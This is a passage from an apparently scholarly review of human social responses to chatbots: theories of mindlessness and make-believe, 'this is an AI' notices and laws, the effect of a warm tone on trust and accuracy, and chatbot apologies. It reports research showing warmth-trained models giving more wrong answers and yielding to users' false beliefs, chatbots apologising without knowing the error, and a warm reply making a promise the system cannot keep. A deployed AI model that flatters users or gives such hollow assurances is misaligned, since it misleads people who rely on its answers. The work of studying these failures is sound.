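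Learned scripts could make chatbots safer or more dangerous. One user may have learned to skip the apology and look for what has changed in the answer. Another may have learned from years of using reliable calculators and satnavs that a machine's output needs no checking. Gambino and colleagues also raise the possibility that people carry habits learned from machines over to other people.

Lombard and Xu try to combine the mindlessness and anthropomorphism explanations. They divide social cues into primary cues, such as a face, a gesture or a human voice, each of which is enough to evoke a social response, and secondary cues, which are not enough on their own. A machine with many strong cues should evoke a mindless response. When the cues are few and weak, as with a car that its owner has named, a social response is more likely to be deliberate.

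Text chatbots are hard to place in this scheme. Lombard and Xu class language as a secondary cue because its effect varies with the wording, but they also hold that responsiveness should be sufficient on its own to prompt a social response. A chatbot that writes fluent replies but has no face or voice therefore seems weak if judged by its language and strong if judged by its responsiveness. The scheme was published in 2021, before ChatGPT, when few people had used a machine that was so fluent but had so few other social cues.

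Xu and colleagues tested whether people process technologies' social cues mindlessly or deliberately, using 834 online participants and 14 technologies, from hardcover books to humanoid robots. One group first listed each technology's social cues, then judged how much pairs of technologies differed in trustworthiness and in the feeling of communicating with someone. The other group made the comparisons first. The researchers mapped each group's answers, placing similar technologies close together. The two groups' maps were almost identical, with correlations of 0.94 for the feeling of communication and 0.90 for trustworthiness. Xu and colleagues infer that people took social cues into account without being asked to, and therefore did so mindlessly.

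The inference is shaky because nobody used any of the technologies during the experiment, and comparing a television with a book on a ten-point scale is a reflective task. The second group may have thought deliberately about voices and faces without a prompt. Still, reminding people to consider social cues barely changed their judgements.

Kaptelinin and Dalli (2025), in *Understanding Contextual Framing*, argue that whether a person experiences an artefact as a partner or a tool depends on the situation, and they reject the idea that a machine's cues have a fixed social effect. The same person could treat a chatbot as a unit converter at one time and a confidant at another, even if its wording stayed the same. This would help explain why results vary so much between experiments. But to test the idea, researchers would have to specify in advance which situations make people respond socially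 to a machine. Otherwise they could attribute any result to a difference in context.

### Make-believe

Philosophers have proposed that users knowingly play along. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, starts from the puzzle that people can learn from a chatbot's output even though many theories of language imply that it is literally meaningless. Someone who asks Siri for the capital of Burkina Faso and hears "Ouagadougou", for example, has learned something. Some of these theories require a speaker who intends to communicate something. Others require words to have the right causal links to the things they name, or a speaker who follows conventions and could have done otherwise. Chatbots seem to meet none of these requirements.

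Mallory's solution is that the output works like a prop in a game of make-believe. A child who plays with a doll imagines that it is a baby, and an actor can stab Caesar with a banana if the audience goes along with it, whatever the banana's grower intended. Likewise, a chatbot's text can serve as a prop in a game in which somebody is speaking, although nobody meant anything by the text. Such games can also teach people about the real world. A listener who is told that the town of Crotone lies on the arch of the Italian boot imagines a boot and learns where Crotone is.

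Mallory argues that people can find meaning in a chatbot's words without being deluded, while allowing that some are deluded. The argument is less effective against the mindlessness explanation, because a person acting from habit is neither deluded nor pretending. Few users would describe asking for a spreadsheet formula as a game. Philosophers who explain these responses as make-believe can reply that people often play along without noticing, but make-believe of that kind is close to following a social script out of habit.

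Users can learn facts from a game of make-believe. Picturing Italy as a boot teaches geography because Italy has that shape. The name "Ouagadougou" is useful for a similar reason, since the system's output is linked, through its data, to facts about Burkina Faso. The speaker's remorse or goodwill may have no such link, and in that case it is only part of the fiction. A careful user would then accept the facts without believing in the remorse or goodwill, and the risk argument is about users who believe in both.

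A fiction can still harm people who know it is fiction. In *Real Feeling and Fictional Time in Human-AI Interactions*, Krueger and Roberts (2024) defend the view that people engage in make-believe when they deal with chatbots. They say users imagine that the chatbot has a life of its own, which continues when nobody is looking. They also argue that complex chatbots encourage deeper emotional involvement and can prolong or intensify what the user feels. In *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI*, Friend and Goffin (2025) conclude that the make-believe account offers insight but does not resolve the ethical worries, such as dependency and exploitation.

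The explanations can be compared by what they imply about a notice that reads "this is an AI":

| Explanation | Where the social response comes from | Likely effect of the notice |
|---|---|---|
| Mindlessness | A cue triggers a script for dealing with people | Little, unless it makes the user stop and think at the right moment |
| Anthropomorphism | The user attributes a mind to the machine | Some, if the user learns from it how the machine works; less if the impression is automatic |
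| Source orientation | The user responds to whoever seems to be speaking | Large if the user thought it was a person, small otherwise |
| Learned machine scripts | The user follows habits formed with earlier machines | It calls up those habits, whether they are careful or careless |
| Context | The situation makes the machine a partner or a tool | It depends on the situation |
| Make-believe | The user knowingly plays along | None on belief, though it may spoil the game |

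### Flattery and distraction as a test

The communication researcher Eun-Ju Lee tested two of these explanations against each other in *What Triggers Social Responses to Flattering Computers?* (2010). Lee compared how people responded to flattery and to generic comments from a computer. If people respond to flattery because they see the computer as human-like, flattery should work better when the computer is more human-like. If they respond mindlessly, it should work best on people who think less analytically or are distracted.

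In one experiment, some participants saw a cartoon character and others saw only text. Lombard and Xu report that the character made the computer seem more attractive and trustworthy but did not increase the effect of flattery. Lee's companion study, *How speech type and users’ cognitive style affect social responses to computers* (2010), replaced the cartoon with a recorded human voice, and flattery worked no better than it did with synthetic speech. These results count against the simple version of the anthropomorphism explanation. Less analytical people responded more strongly to flattery, as expected if social responses are mindless, but Lee was cautious about this finding because intuitive thinking is not the same as mindless thinking.

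The other experiment in *What Triggers Social Responses* gave some participants a second task to do at the same time. Those without one liked the flattering computer better than the generic one, but they were more suspicious of what it told them and more likely to dismiss its answers. Among participants who were busy with the second task, the suspicion disappeared. (Xu and colleagues describe the finding the other way round, with busy people growing more suspicious, but Lee's own abstract reports that distraction removed the negative effects.)

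A theory of how people judge each other helps explain why they respond socially to a machine. Gilbert, Pelham and Krull (1988), in *On Cognitive Busyness*, proposed that observers identify what a person is doing, infer a trait from it, and then correct for the circumstances, with the last step being the easiest to disrupt. They showed some participants a person behaving anxiously in a situation that would make most people anxious. Others listened to a political speech whose reader had been given no choice about what to write. Participants who had nothing else to do took the circumstances into account, but busy participants had more trouble doing so. Flattery from a computer may work similarly, in that people warm to it at once but need some effort to consider that the computer would say the same to anybody.

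Lee's results best fit the explanation that people first respond mindlessly and then deliberately correct themselves. Mindlessness alone does not explain the suspicion, which came from people who were paying attention. Make-believe fits less well, because people who know that the praise is part of a game should hardly need spare attention to discount it. If the participants had learned to ignore praise from machines automatically, they would presumably have kept ignoring it while distracted, so they had probably not learned to do this. People who have used chatbots every day for three years may have learned it since. The experiment has little bearing on source orientation, because suspicion of a flattering program would look the same as suspicion of its makers.

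The result both supports and weakens premise 4. Flattery lowered people's reliance on the computer when they were paying attention. Distraction removed this effect but did not raise reliance above its normal level. The computer's compliments were also canned, and a language model's praise for a particular sentence in a user's essay may be harder to recognize as flattery. Still, people who ask a chatbot for help are usually in the middle of something else. A programmer trying to fix a fault before a deadline is much like Lee's busy participants.

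### Whether it helps to say "this is an AI"

Disclosing that a chatbot is a machine can have large effects when people would otherwise think it was a person. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, studied sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial company. A chatbot that did not disclose that it was a machine sold as much as proficient human staff. When it disclosed this at the start of the call, purchases fell by almost 80 per cent. Customers became curt and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although its sales talk was the same. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues (2019) found a similar pattern in a game in which two players can cooperate or exploit each other. Programs were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but only when people thought the programs were human.

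Disclosure seems to have less effect on what people believe. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed about 1,600 Americans AI-written messages about public policy. Participants saw a label naming an AI as the author, a label naming a human expert, or no label. The messages shifted opinions by nearly ten percentage points on average, and the labels did not significantly change that shift or how accurate people judged the messages to be. Together, the experiments suggest that a label may make people feel somewhat less warmly toward the machine without changing how much they rely on it, which is in line with the review by Zhou and colleagues. However, the policy messages were single texts outside any conversation, so they are only indirect evidence about chatbots.

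Users of ChatGPT or a companion app, a chatbot sold for friendship or romance, already know that it is an AI. A notice telling them so is therefore a reminder, and there is much less evidence about reminders than about disclosures to people who didn't know. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo argue in *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky* (2026) that reminders are unlikely to do much for people who knowingly sought out a chatbot, and could make isolated users feel worse by pointing out that their confidant is not real.

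Lawmakers have nevertheless begun requiring companies to tell users when they are talking to a machine. Since November 2025, New York has required operators of AI companions to tell users that they are not communicating with a human, at the start of an interaction (though no more than once a day) and at least every three hours if it continues. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, generally requires a notice only if a reasonable person could be misled into thinking that a companion chatbot is human. But if the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must always disclose the AI and, by default, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. The European Union's AI Act covers chatbots in general. Since August 2026, it has required providers to ensure that people know they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious.

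The European rule and California's rule for adults are meant to keep people from mistaking a bot for a person, and the sales experiment suggests that they will matter where a bot could pass for one. New York's reminders, and California's for minors, go to people who mostly know already that they are talking to a machine. If Lee's results carry over to chatbots, the timing of a reminder matters more than its frequency, because users need to be thinking critically when they decide whether to accept an answer. Someone who asks a companion chatbot about mixing two medicines and leaves after ten minutes may see a notice at the beginning, before any answer, and will never reach the one due at three hours. A note beside the answer showing which part to check, and where, would come at a better time and give the user new information.

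## Warm and empathic tone

A notice that a chatbot is an AI appears once, or every few hours, but the chatbot's tone is part of every reply. Psychologists hold that people judge each other mainly on warmth (whether someone means well) and competence (whether they are capable). Text has no smile or voice, so readers infer warmth from friendly wording, signs of interest in them, and validation (acknowledging their feelings as understandable). *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) defines a model's warmth as the degree to which its output leads users to think that it means well.

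Warmth is different from politeness, agreement and competence. Suppose a user writes that they have had a cold for a week, are exhausted, and want antibiotics to clear it up. A warm reply can contradict them: "A week of that sounds miserable. Antibiotics won't shorten it, though, because colds are viral." The reply "Please note that antibiotics do not treat colds" is polite and correct but not warm. "Correct. Your reasoning is better than most doctors'" agrees with the user and flatters them, but sounds cold.

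A reply can also use friendly words without addressing the user. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how models respond to users who press for a particular answer, uses a "strip test" in which the judge ignores the warm words and checks whether the rest of the reply addresses the person who shared the problem. A reply that begins "I'm so sorry to hear that!" and then recites general facts about viruses would fail.

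### How warmth affects trust

Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, varied these qualities separately. Their 115 participants, aged about 21 on average, chatted with Google's Gemini 2.0 and knew that it was an AI. For 58 of them, the model was instructed to show minimal, medium or maximal warmth and competence, in all nine combinations. For the other 57, it was instructed to show nine combinations of cognitive empathy, which is understanding what someone thinks or feels, and affective empathy, which is sharing the feeling. Each person had 18 exchanges about a single topic and rated the chatbot after every two.

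The table gives the change in the average rating, on a seven-point scale, between the minimal and the maximal level of each quality.

| Rating | Warmth | Competence | Cognitive empathy | Affective empathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness | +1.3 | no significant effect | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| Closeness to the user | +0.8 | +0.4 | +0.2 | +0.3 |
| Trust | +0.6 | +2.3 | +0.5 | no significant effect |
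| Usefulness | +0.5 | +3.0 | +0.9 | no significant effect |

Warmth mainly made the chatbot seem more human and made people feel closer to it, while competence mainly made it seem trustworthy and useful. Warmth also raised trust, but only about a quarter as much as competence did. Nearly all of that increase came between minimal and medium warmth, and the step from medium to maximal made no detectable difference. A company whose chatbot is already fairly warm may therefore gain little trust by making it warmer.

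Making the chatbot warmer raised participants' ratings of its competence by 0.4 points, and making it more competent raised their ratings of its warmth by 0.9 points. Participants may therefore have trusted the warmer chatbot more partly because it also seemed more competent.

The study probably overstates what a warm tone does in ordinary use. Each participant encountered every level of warmth in turn, which made the differences easy to notice. The model's instructions also associated warmth with "friendliness, trustworthiness, kindness, and sincerity", so they asked it to seem trustworthy as well as friendly. The researchers measured trust with a single question and didn't test whether anyone relied on a wrong answer. Kadambi and colleagues warn that a very friendly but incompetent chatbot seemed less human, but their analysis found no significant interaction between warmth and competence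 on that rating.

Some participants discussed personal topics (relationships or a healthy lifestyle), and others discussed factual ones (biology or nineteenth-century American history). In the group where warmth and competence varied, people who discussed personal topics rated the chatbot as more human-like (4.1 against 3.3) and felt closer to it (2.5 against 1.7). Trust, usefulness and perceived competence did not differ significantly, but with about thirty people for each type of topic, the study could have missed a modest effect. Equal trust is not necessarily reassuring, because users can't check advice about leaving a partner in a reference work, as they can a date in American history.

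A much larger experiment found no general effect on trust. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 2,400 people in six countries chat with GPT-4o for about four minutes on everyday subjects such as food. They varied the chatbot's presentation (a name, a human emoji, casual language, irregular response times) and its sociability (warmth, empathy, follow-up questions). When both were high, users rated the chatbot 0.39 points more human-like on a five-point scale and wrote more to it. But in a game with real rewards, where users chose how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot, they gave almost the same amount to the most and least human-like versions. The sample was large enough to rule out all but a small effect.

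Results in some countries differed from the average. Human-like design raised reported trust in Brazil, but in Japan the human-like presentation without the added sociability lowered it. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues treat these results as exploratory because they had only about 100 people per version in each country and compared several outcomes.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The least sociable chatbot in the larger experiment was factual and task-oriented, and may have been about as warm as the medium level in the smaller one. In the smaller experiment, too, warmth beyond that level added no trust. The points game also measures something other than belief in what a chatbot says, and participants didn't need the chatbot to be right in a four-minute chat about food.

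People may not notice how warmth affects them. In an earlier study by the same team, 1,100 people in ten countries explained what had or had not made a chatbot seem human. About a third mentioned the flow of the conversation, and fewer than one in 200 mentioned warmth. Yet in the experiment by Kadambi and colleagues, warmth had the largest effect on how human the chatbot seemed. This would fit the mindlessness explanation, although people may also have counted warmth as part of a good conversation.

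### How warmth affects reliance

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) came close to running the test that premise 4 requires. They gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions, such as which animals other than primates first recognised themselves in a mirror. A chatbot based on GPT-4.1 suggested an answer to each question, three of which were right and three wrong.

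Roughly half of the participants saw neutral answers. The others saw the same answers rewritten in a warm style that opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and emotional words, and ended with a cheerful offer of further help. All participants could search the web or consult other chatbots, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

When the chatbot was wrong, people agreed with the warm version more often than with the neutral one. Whether they checked an answer depended mainly on existing attitudes, such as their trust in chatbots. Some people checked everything, while others checked nothing. So warmth seems to have affected what people accepted rather than whether they looked for a second source. This directly supports premise 4, because the rewriting did not make the chatbot more accurate.

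The difference in tone was only modest. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the warm chatbot 5.7 for warmth and the neutral one 4.8, already above the midpoint. But the result rests on six questions that Yazan and colleagues chose because chatbots tend to get them wrong, and a chatbot that is wrong half the time gives users more reason for doubt than current products do. The researchers also tested for several effects, of which this was one. They suggest that greater uncertainty causes it, but another experiment would have to confirm this.

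### Whether training for warmth causes errors

In that experiment, the researchers decided when the chatbot was wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute tested whether making a model warmer causes it to be wrong more often. They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT, containing 3,667 replies, and instructed GPT-4o to rewrite each reply in a warmer style while preserving its meaning and factual accuracy. They then fine-tuned, or further trained, five finished models on the rewritten replies, ranging from a small version of Meta's Llama to GPT-4o.

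The original and the warm version of each model then answered up to 500 questions from each of four standard collections. The original models got between 4 and 35 per cent wrong, depending on the task. The warm models' error rates were 8.6 percentage points higher on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. In a web summary with the same title, the Oxford Internet Institute (2026) gives the example of whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models call this a hoax, but a warm one might answer that coughing is "an interesting response" and can sometimes bring relief.

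Across models and tasks, warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 points on average. The paper's abstract mentions increases of 10 to 30 points, which presumably refers to the worse combinations of model and situation. The gap between warm and original models also depended on what users added to the question:

| Content of the user's message | Additional errors by the warm models, in percentage points |
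|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| The question and a false belief | 11 |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

A user might express a false belief by adding "I think the answer is London" to a question about the capital of France. Such additions reduced the accuracy of the original models, but reduced that of the warm models more. Expressions of anger, happiness or closeness did not significantly change the accuracy gap between the warm and original models.

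Ibrahim and colleagues ran several checks to see whether warmth was the cause. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of mathematics and broad knowledge, except that the small Llama model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They refused harmful requests at similar rates. Their replies were shorter, but controlling for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

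In the most informative check, the researchers trained three of the five models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be cold, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the original models' to 13 below. If fine-tuning alone had caused the errors, the cold models' error rates should have risen similarly.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two reasons why a model makes new mistakes after training on replies that were supposed to contain none. The first is that people often soften the truth or tell white lies to be kind, so models learn warm wording and accommodating behaviour together. Training that strengthens one may then strengthen the other. The second is that human raters may reward warmth over correctness. There is no direct evidence yet for either explanation.

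Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that the study's explanation is wrong. They fine-tuned three small models, of about eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on nearly 16,000 conversations from the same source, using one version with the original replies and another with warm ones. On the questions about general knowledge, misconceptions and medicine, the models lost an average of 6.3 points with the original replies and 5.9 with the warm ones (averages calculated from the published results), so the warm tone did not add to the loss. Shi and colleagues attribute most of the loss to a mismatch between the long, varied training conversations and the short test questions.

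This objection is serious for small models but weaker for large ones. The Oxford team made cold versions of only its three larger models, and those still performed well, whereas Shi and colleagues did not fine-tune any model of that size. A mismatch between conversations and test questions also doesn't readily explain why the gap grew when a user was sad. However, Shi and colleagues' own models give mixed evidence on this last point. When they put factual questions in an emotional setting, honesty scores rose in every case, while accuracy in medical reasoning fell in five of six. One model sometimes responded to an emotional medical question with crisis-support contacts instead of an answer.

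The Oxford team's 2025 preprint was titled *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. The published paper's more cautious title, that such training "can reduce accuracy", fits the evidence better.

### What warmth tells the user

Premise 3 concerns the information in a social cue, and premise 4 concerns the response to it. Between people, warmth is evidence about intentions and much weaker evidence about knowledge. People have usually seen how a friend's kindness varies, and can allow for it when the friend praises their singing. A chatbot's warmth can come from a few thousand rewritten training examples, and the developer can apply it to every user and every subject at once. Warmth produced this way is evidence of the developer's choice of style, not of goodwill towards the user.

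In the Oxford models, a warmer tone went with more errors, which made warmth a misleading cue and not just an uninformative one. Users who trusted a warm model more than its original would have put more trust in the less accurate model. The people most exposed would be those who turn to a chatbot when they feel low, since the gap in accuracy widened when users expressed sadness.

However, the evidence for this combination comes from separate studies. Kadambi and colleagues measured trust but not accuracy, the Oxford team measured accuracy without giving users a decision to make, and Yazan and colleagues fixed the accuracy in advance. To test the combination directly, researchers would have to let people use an original model and its warm version for the same questions, and count how many of each model's errors they accept. Both the extra errors and the extra trust might be smaller in a real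 product, and their combined effect depends on how often users would have caught the errors anyway.

### What warmth is good for

People want more than accuracy from a conversation. Karami and colleagues list comfort, motivation and a sense of connection among the benefits of human-like chatbots, along with easier access for people who struggle with technology. Disclosure can help or harm the user. A person who feels at ease may mention a second medicine they are taking, which allows a better answer, but they may also give a company private information they would otherwise have kept to themselves.

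In *Who Cares?*, Branch and Covaci compare warm and neutral replies that two versions of a GPT-5.2 assistant wrote to the same messages. In one case, a person in acute distress has not slept for days and doesn't want to call anyone. Both replies direct the person to emergency services or a crisis line and offer to help write to someone they trust. Branch and Covaci argue that the warm reply may make the person more willing to keep seeking help, since people in a crisis often give up after one attempt. But the warm reply also includes "I can stay with you", a promise of company that the system cannot keep after the session ends.

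In another case, a public authority has rejected someone's application and the person asks its chatbot why. A sympathetic reply may help them persist with the paperwork, but it is odd for the chatbot to express regret about a decision made by the institution it represents. A neutral reply that asks for the text of the notice and promises to find the reason, the deadline and the available appeals may be more considerate for this task.

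Branch and Covaci base these arguments on constructed examples and did not test how users respond. The experiments they cite had mixed results. Empathic cues have improved people's attitudes to a chatbot and their willingness to engage with it, perhaps most on sensitive health topics. In a study of a vaccination chatbot, however, supportive phrasing made users feel less autonomous when the chatbot often failed to answer their questions. Branch and Covaci conclude that a warm style raises expectations and is appropriate where the system can meet them.

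A developer who responded to the Oxford study by making every chatbot cold would therefore lose something valuable, and perhaps some of the accuracy too. Users don't benefit from a correct answer if its tone makes them leave before reading it.

### Whether newer models separate warmth from error

The Oxford models date from 2024. Pulipaka and colleagues tested eight current models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, in conversations with a simulated user who keeps pressing for a preferred answer. A judging model scored the replies separately for sycophancy and for whether they accurately acknowledged the user's feelings and circumstances while leaving decisions to the user.

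With an ordinary system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), the models failed on sycophancy in 26 to 64 per cent of the relevant scenarios, but seven of the eight failed on acknowledgement in at most 5.5 per cent. So most current models are reliably considerate but much less reliably firm. The scenarios were deliberately difficult, so these rates do not estimate how often the failures occur in everyday use.

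Two of the models show that warmth and sycophancy do not always go together. Grok 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra had almost the same rate of sycophancy, 26 and 27 per cent. But Grok failed to acknowledge users properly in 26 per cent of the scenarios that tested this, and GPT-6 Astra in only 1 per cent. Coldness therefore does not explain GPT-6 Astra's comparatively low rate of sycophancy.

Instructions made a large difference. When the prompt told models to put accuracy first, GPT-6 Astra's sycophancy rate fell from 27 to 3 per cent, but its failures of acknowledgement rose from 1 to 16 per cent. Gemini 3.8 Flash's sycophancy rate fell from 64 to 7 per cent, and its failures of acknowledgement rose from 5.5 to 42 per cent. Pulipaka and colleagues then wrote a prompt that asked for both firmness and proportionate warmth, and tested it on four models. Sycophancy fell by about half or more, to 8 per cent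 for GPT-6 Astra and 25 per cent for Gemini, and none of the four models failed on acknowledgement in more than 2 of 110 scenarios. They had tuned this prompt to their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere, but the results suggest that much of the conflict between warmth and firmness is avoidable.

A prompt is easy to change, so a developer may want to build the balance into the model. Shi and colleagues tried this by fine-tuning their small models on 4,803 examples. With warm replies throughout, the models lost only about half a point on average on general knowledge, misconceptions and medicine, compared with nearly six points after training on the warm conversations. The examples came from the training portions of mostly the same question collections as the test questions, so the improvement is less surprising, and it is unclear how far it extends to other questions.

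One result from the same experiment favours the Oxford team. Uniform warmth lowered all three models' honesty scores by 9 to 23 points on a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Shi and colleagues also trained versions to be direct for mathematics, firm against a user's mistaken opinion, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. These scored higher on honesty than the uniformly warm versions in all three cases, although two still scored lower than the original model. Warmth appears to do less harm when it is limited to the tasks that call for it.

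Rewarding warmth alone looks like a poor training method. In a single preliminary run, Shi and colleagues tried to make a small Qwen model more empathic with reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Its empathy improved, but its factual recall and honesty got worse. Ibrahim and colleagues propose rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as skilled therapists' replies.

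Developers can also adjust tone without retraining. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a method that adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity to make its behaviour more or less relationship-seeking. A preliminary study with 297 people confirmed that the behaviour changed in even steps with the setting and that abilities such as coherent writing stayed intact. The researchers then used the method in a four-week trial with 2,028 British adults. However, a coherent answer can still be inaccurate, including a warm answer about coughing and heart attacks. Running the steered model on the Oxford questions, with and without an expression of sadness, would test whether this method avoids the errors that came with fine-tuning.

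## Apology

A language model usually apologises just after the user has found a mistake, or thinks they have. The user then has to decide whether to believe the next answer, and between people an apology helps with that decision. Suppose a colleague has sent an invoice to the wrong client and says, "I picked the wrong address from the list. That was my fault. I've rung both clients, and I'll check the address in future." The colleague has admitted the facts, accepted responsibility and promised to change. Others now have some reason to trust the next invoice, partly because the colleague will look worse if the mistake happens again after this admission.

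Chatbots produce similar words without this background. In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) describe a user who opened a chat with Microsoft's Copilot by complaining that an earlier answer had cost them $130. Copilot replied that it was "really sorry to hear that" and that it wanted "to help make things right". It also asked what the topic had been, so it apologised without knowing what the mistake was or whether there had been one.

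### Rote and full apologies

The philosopher Nick Smith, in *I Was Wrong* (2008), calls the most serious kind of apology "categorical" and lists twelve features typical of it. Magnus and colleagues contrast it with a "rote" apology, such as the recording a bank plays to apologise to callers on hold. The recording is worth little more to callers than music would be. It acknowledges the delay and reaches the people affected, which are two of the twelve features, but it has at most one or two of the other ten.

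The table compares Smith's features with what a current chatbot can do. Magnus and colleagues discuss only some of these features individually, so several entries extend their reasoning and are open to dispute.

| Feature of a categorical apology | Can a chatbot meet it? |
|---|---|
| 1. It acknowledges the facts | Yes, if the chatbot has correctly identified the error |
| 2. It accepts responsibility | In words only |
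| 3. It comes from the party to blame | Doubtful; the developer is a better candidate |
| 4. It names the real harm and not a lesser one | Sometimes, if the user has described the harm |
| 5. It identifies the moral principle at stake | Sometimes in words, but not reliably |
| 6. Both sides share that principle | Unclear |
| 7. It recognises the victim as a moral agent | In words only |
| 8. It conveys unconditional regret | In words only |
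| 9. It reaches the victim | Yes |
| 10. It commits the speaker to reform and redress | Partly; the chatbot can correct this answer but can seldom guarantee the next |
| 11. The speaker has sincere intentions | No, according to Magnus and colleagues |
| 12. The speaker feels sorrow, guilt or sympathy | No, according to Magnus and colleagues |

A language model can write a suitable sentence for every row of the table, so its apologies can look much fuller than the bank's recording. But Smith treats the list as an ideal, and many sincere human apologies lack several of the features. The table therefore shows only that chatbot apologies have little value as apologies, not that they aren't apologies at all. Magnus and colleagues argue for the stronger conclusion.

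### The argument that chatbots cannot apologise

One of their arguments is about language, and runs roughly as follows:

1. To apologise is to perform an act. An umpire who calls a player out changes the state of the game, while a spectator who shouts the same word does not, because the spectator lacks the standing.
2. This act requires first-person attitudes. The speaker has to think "I did this" and regret it.
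3. A chatbot writes "I" because its training text is full of the word, and echoing other people's first-person sentences does not give it first-person beliefs. Someone who hears "I am angry" concludes that the speaker is angry, not that they are angry themselves.
4. A chatbot therefore cannot perform the act, whatever words it produces.

The argument allows that chatbots may have some beliefs. Magnus and colleagues doubt that they do, but mention the philosophers Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne, who think that the models behind advanced chatbots probably have something like beliefs. Even if Williams and Bayne are right, a chatbot with beliefs about Canberra might be able to make assertions about Canberra, but it would need beliefs about itself to apologize.

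The other argument is about morality:

1. An apology repairs a relationship because each side treats the other as accountable and able to change its behaviour on purpose.
2. This requires an agent that can make plans and sustain a relationship over time.
3. Chatbots have no intentions, and many of them keep nothing from a conversation after the user closes it.
4. If a chatbot does better after apologising, the improvement does not carry out a decision that the apology expressed.
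5. So a chatbot is not the kind of agent that can repair a relationship by apologising.

Magnus and colleagues add that chatbots tend to apologise whenever a user complains, whether or not the complaint is justified. A person who did this just to smooth things over would not be apologising sincerely either.

The premise about memory is becoming outdated fastest, since many chatbots now carry information from one conversation to the next. If a chatbot stored a note to check time zones for a user and acted on it a month later, it would have done something close to keeping a promise. The premises about first-person beliefs and intentions are harder to test, and philosophers disagree about them.

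Requiring feelings for an apology may also be too strict. A company feels no guilt, yet its apology can mean a good deal because it can pay compensation and change its procedures, and its customers or a court can hold it to its promises. Compared with a company, a chatbot most obviously lacks the power to commit anyone to anything. For a user deciding whether to rely on the next answer, this matters more than whether the chatbot feels sorry.

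Mallory argues that people can knowingly make believe that a chatbot's output is testimony, without being deluded. Magnus and colleagues accept this account of assertions for the sake of argument, but they reject extending it to defend the idea that users can treat a chatbot's "I'm sorry" as an apology. They distinguish two sorts of make-believe. A child who pretends that the sofa is a fire engine cares about the fire engine, and a bathtub would do as well. Someone who tells a friend to look just above Orion's belt cares about the actual stars and uses the imaginary hunter to point to them.

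Pretending that a chatbot makes assertions is like using Orion, because it directs the user to claims about the world that may be true. Pretending that it apologises is more like the fire engine, because the user imagines that the chatbot has regrets and intentions but learns nothing about the world outside the game.

Magnus and colleagues recognise that this answer depends on how chatbots behave. They allow that an apology could convey real information if a chatbot apologised more profusely for more serious mistakes, or declined to apologise when it had made none. Whether chatbots do this is an empirical question that the philosophical argument leaves open. Premise 3 of the risk argument depends on that question, not on whether chatbots can truly apologise.

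### How people receive an apology from a machine

Researchers tested apologising computers long before language models. In *Toward a more civilized design* (2004), Tzeng had 269 high school students play a guessing game against a computer. The eight groups differed in the game's difficulty, whether its feedback was apologetic, and whether it showed emotional icons. The apologies made the experience more pleasant, but students judged the program mainly by how well it performed. In a later study with a similar game, Akgun, Cagiltay and Tzeng found that apologetic feedback made players feel more respected and more comfortable. These results suggest that an apology can make people feel better without much changing their judgement of the machine.

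Esterwood and Robert (2022), in *Having The Right Attitude*, counted three studies in which a robot's apology repaired trust, three in which it did not and one in which it made things worse. Differences between people may partly explain these mixed results. In *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair*, a robot helped 400 online participants load boxes in a simulated warehouse and made three mistakes. Its apologies worked better on people who thought the robot had more conscious experience. This fits the explanation that people respond socially because they attribute a mind to the machine. But the same people also responded better when the robot denied its mistakes, so they may simply have been more receptive to whatever it said.

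#### Which kind of apology people prefer

Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, compared three styles of apology from a language-model chatbot. Their preregistered study analysed the choices of 162 people, who read conversations in which a chatbot made a mistake with a user called Alice and repeatedly chose the better of two apologies. In one conversation, the chatbot suggested nursing or teaching to Alice, who had said only that she liked solving problems and working in teams. In another it invented a research reference, and in a third it got the time of a booking wrong.

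The rote version was only "I'm sorry" followed by a corrected answer. The empathic version included "I'm so sorry" and a description of the harm, such as the time a researcher could waste on a false reference. The explanatory version included a cause, for example that the chatbot generates text from patterns in its training data without checking it in real time. The corrected answer was the same in all three.

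Participants preferred explanations overall, and clearly preferred them for the wrong booking time. For the gender bias they preferred empathy, partly because some saw the mention of training data as an excuse. For the invented reference, there was no statistically significant preference between any of the styles. The rote apology came last in every ranking. When participants did choose it, 61 per cent of the reasons they gave were that it was short and direct.

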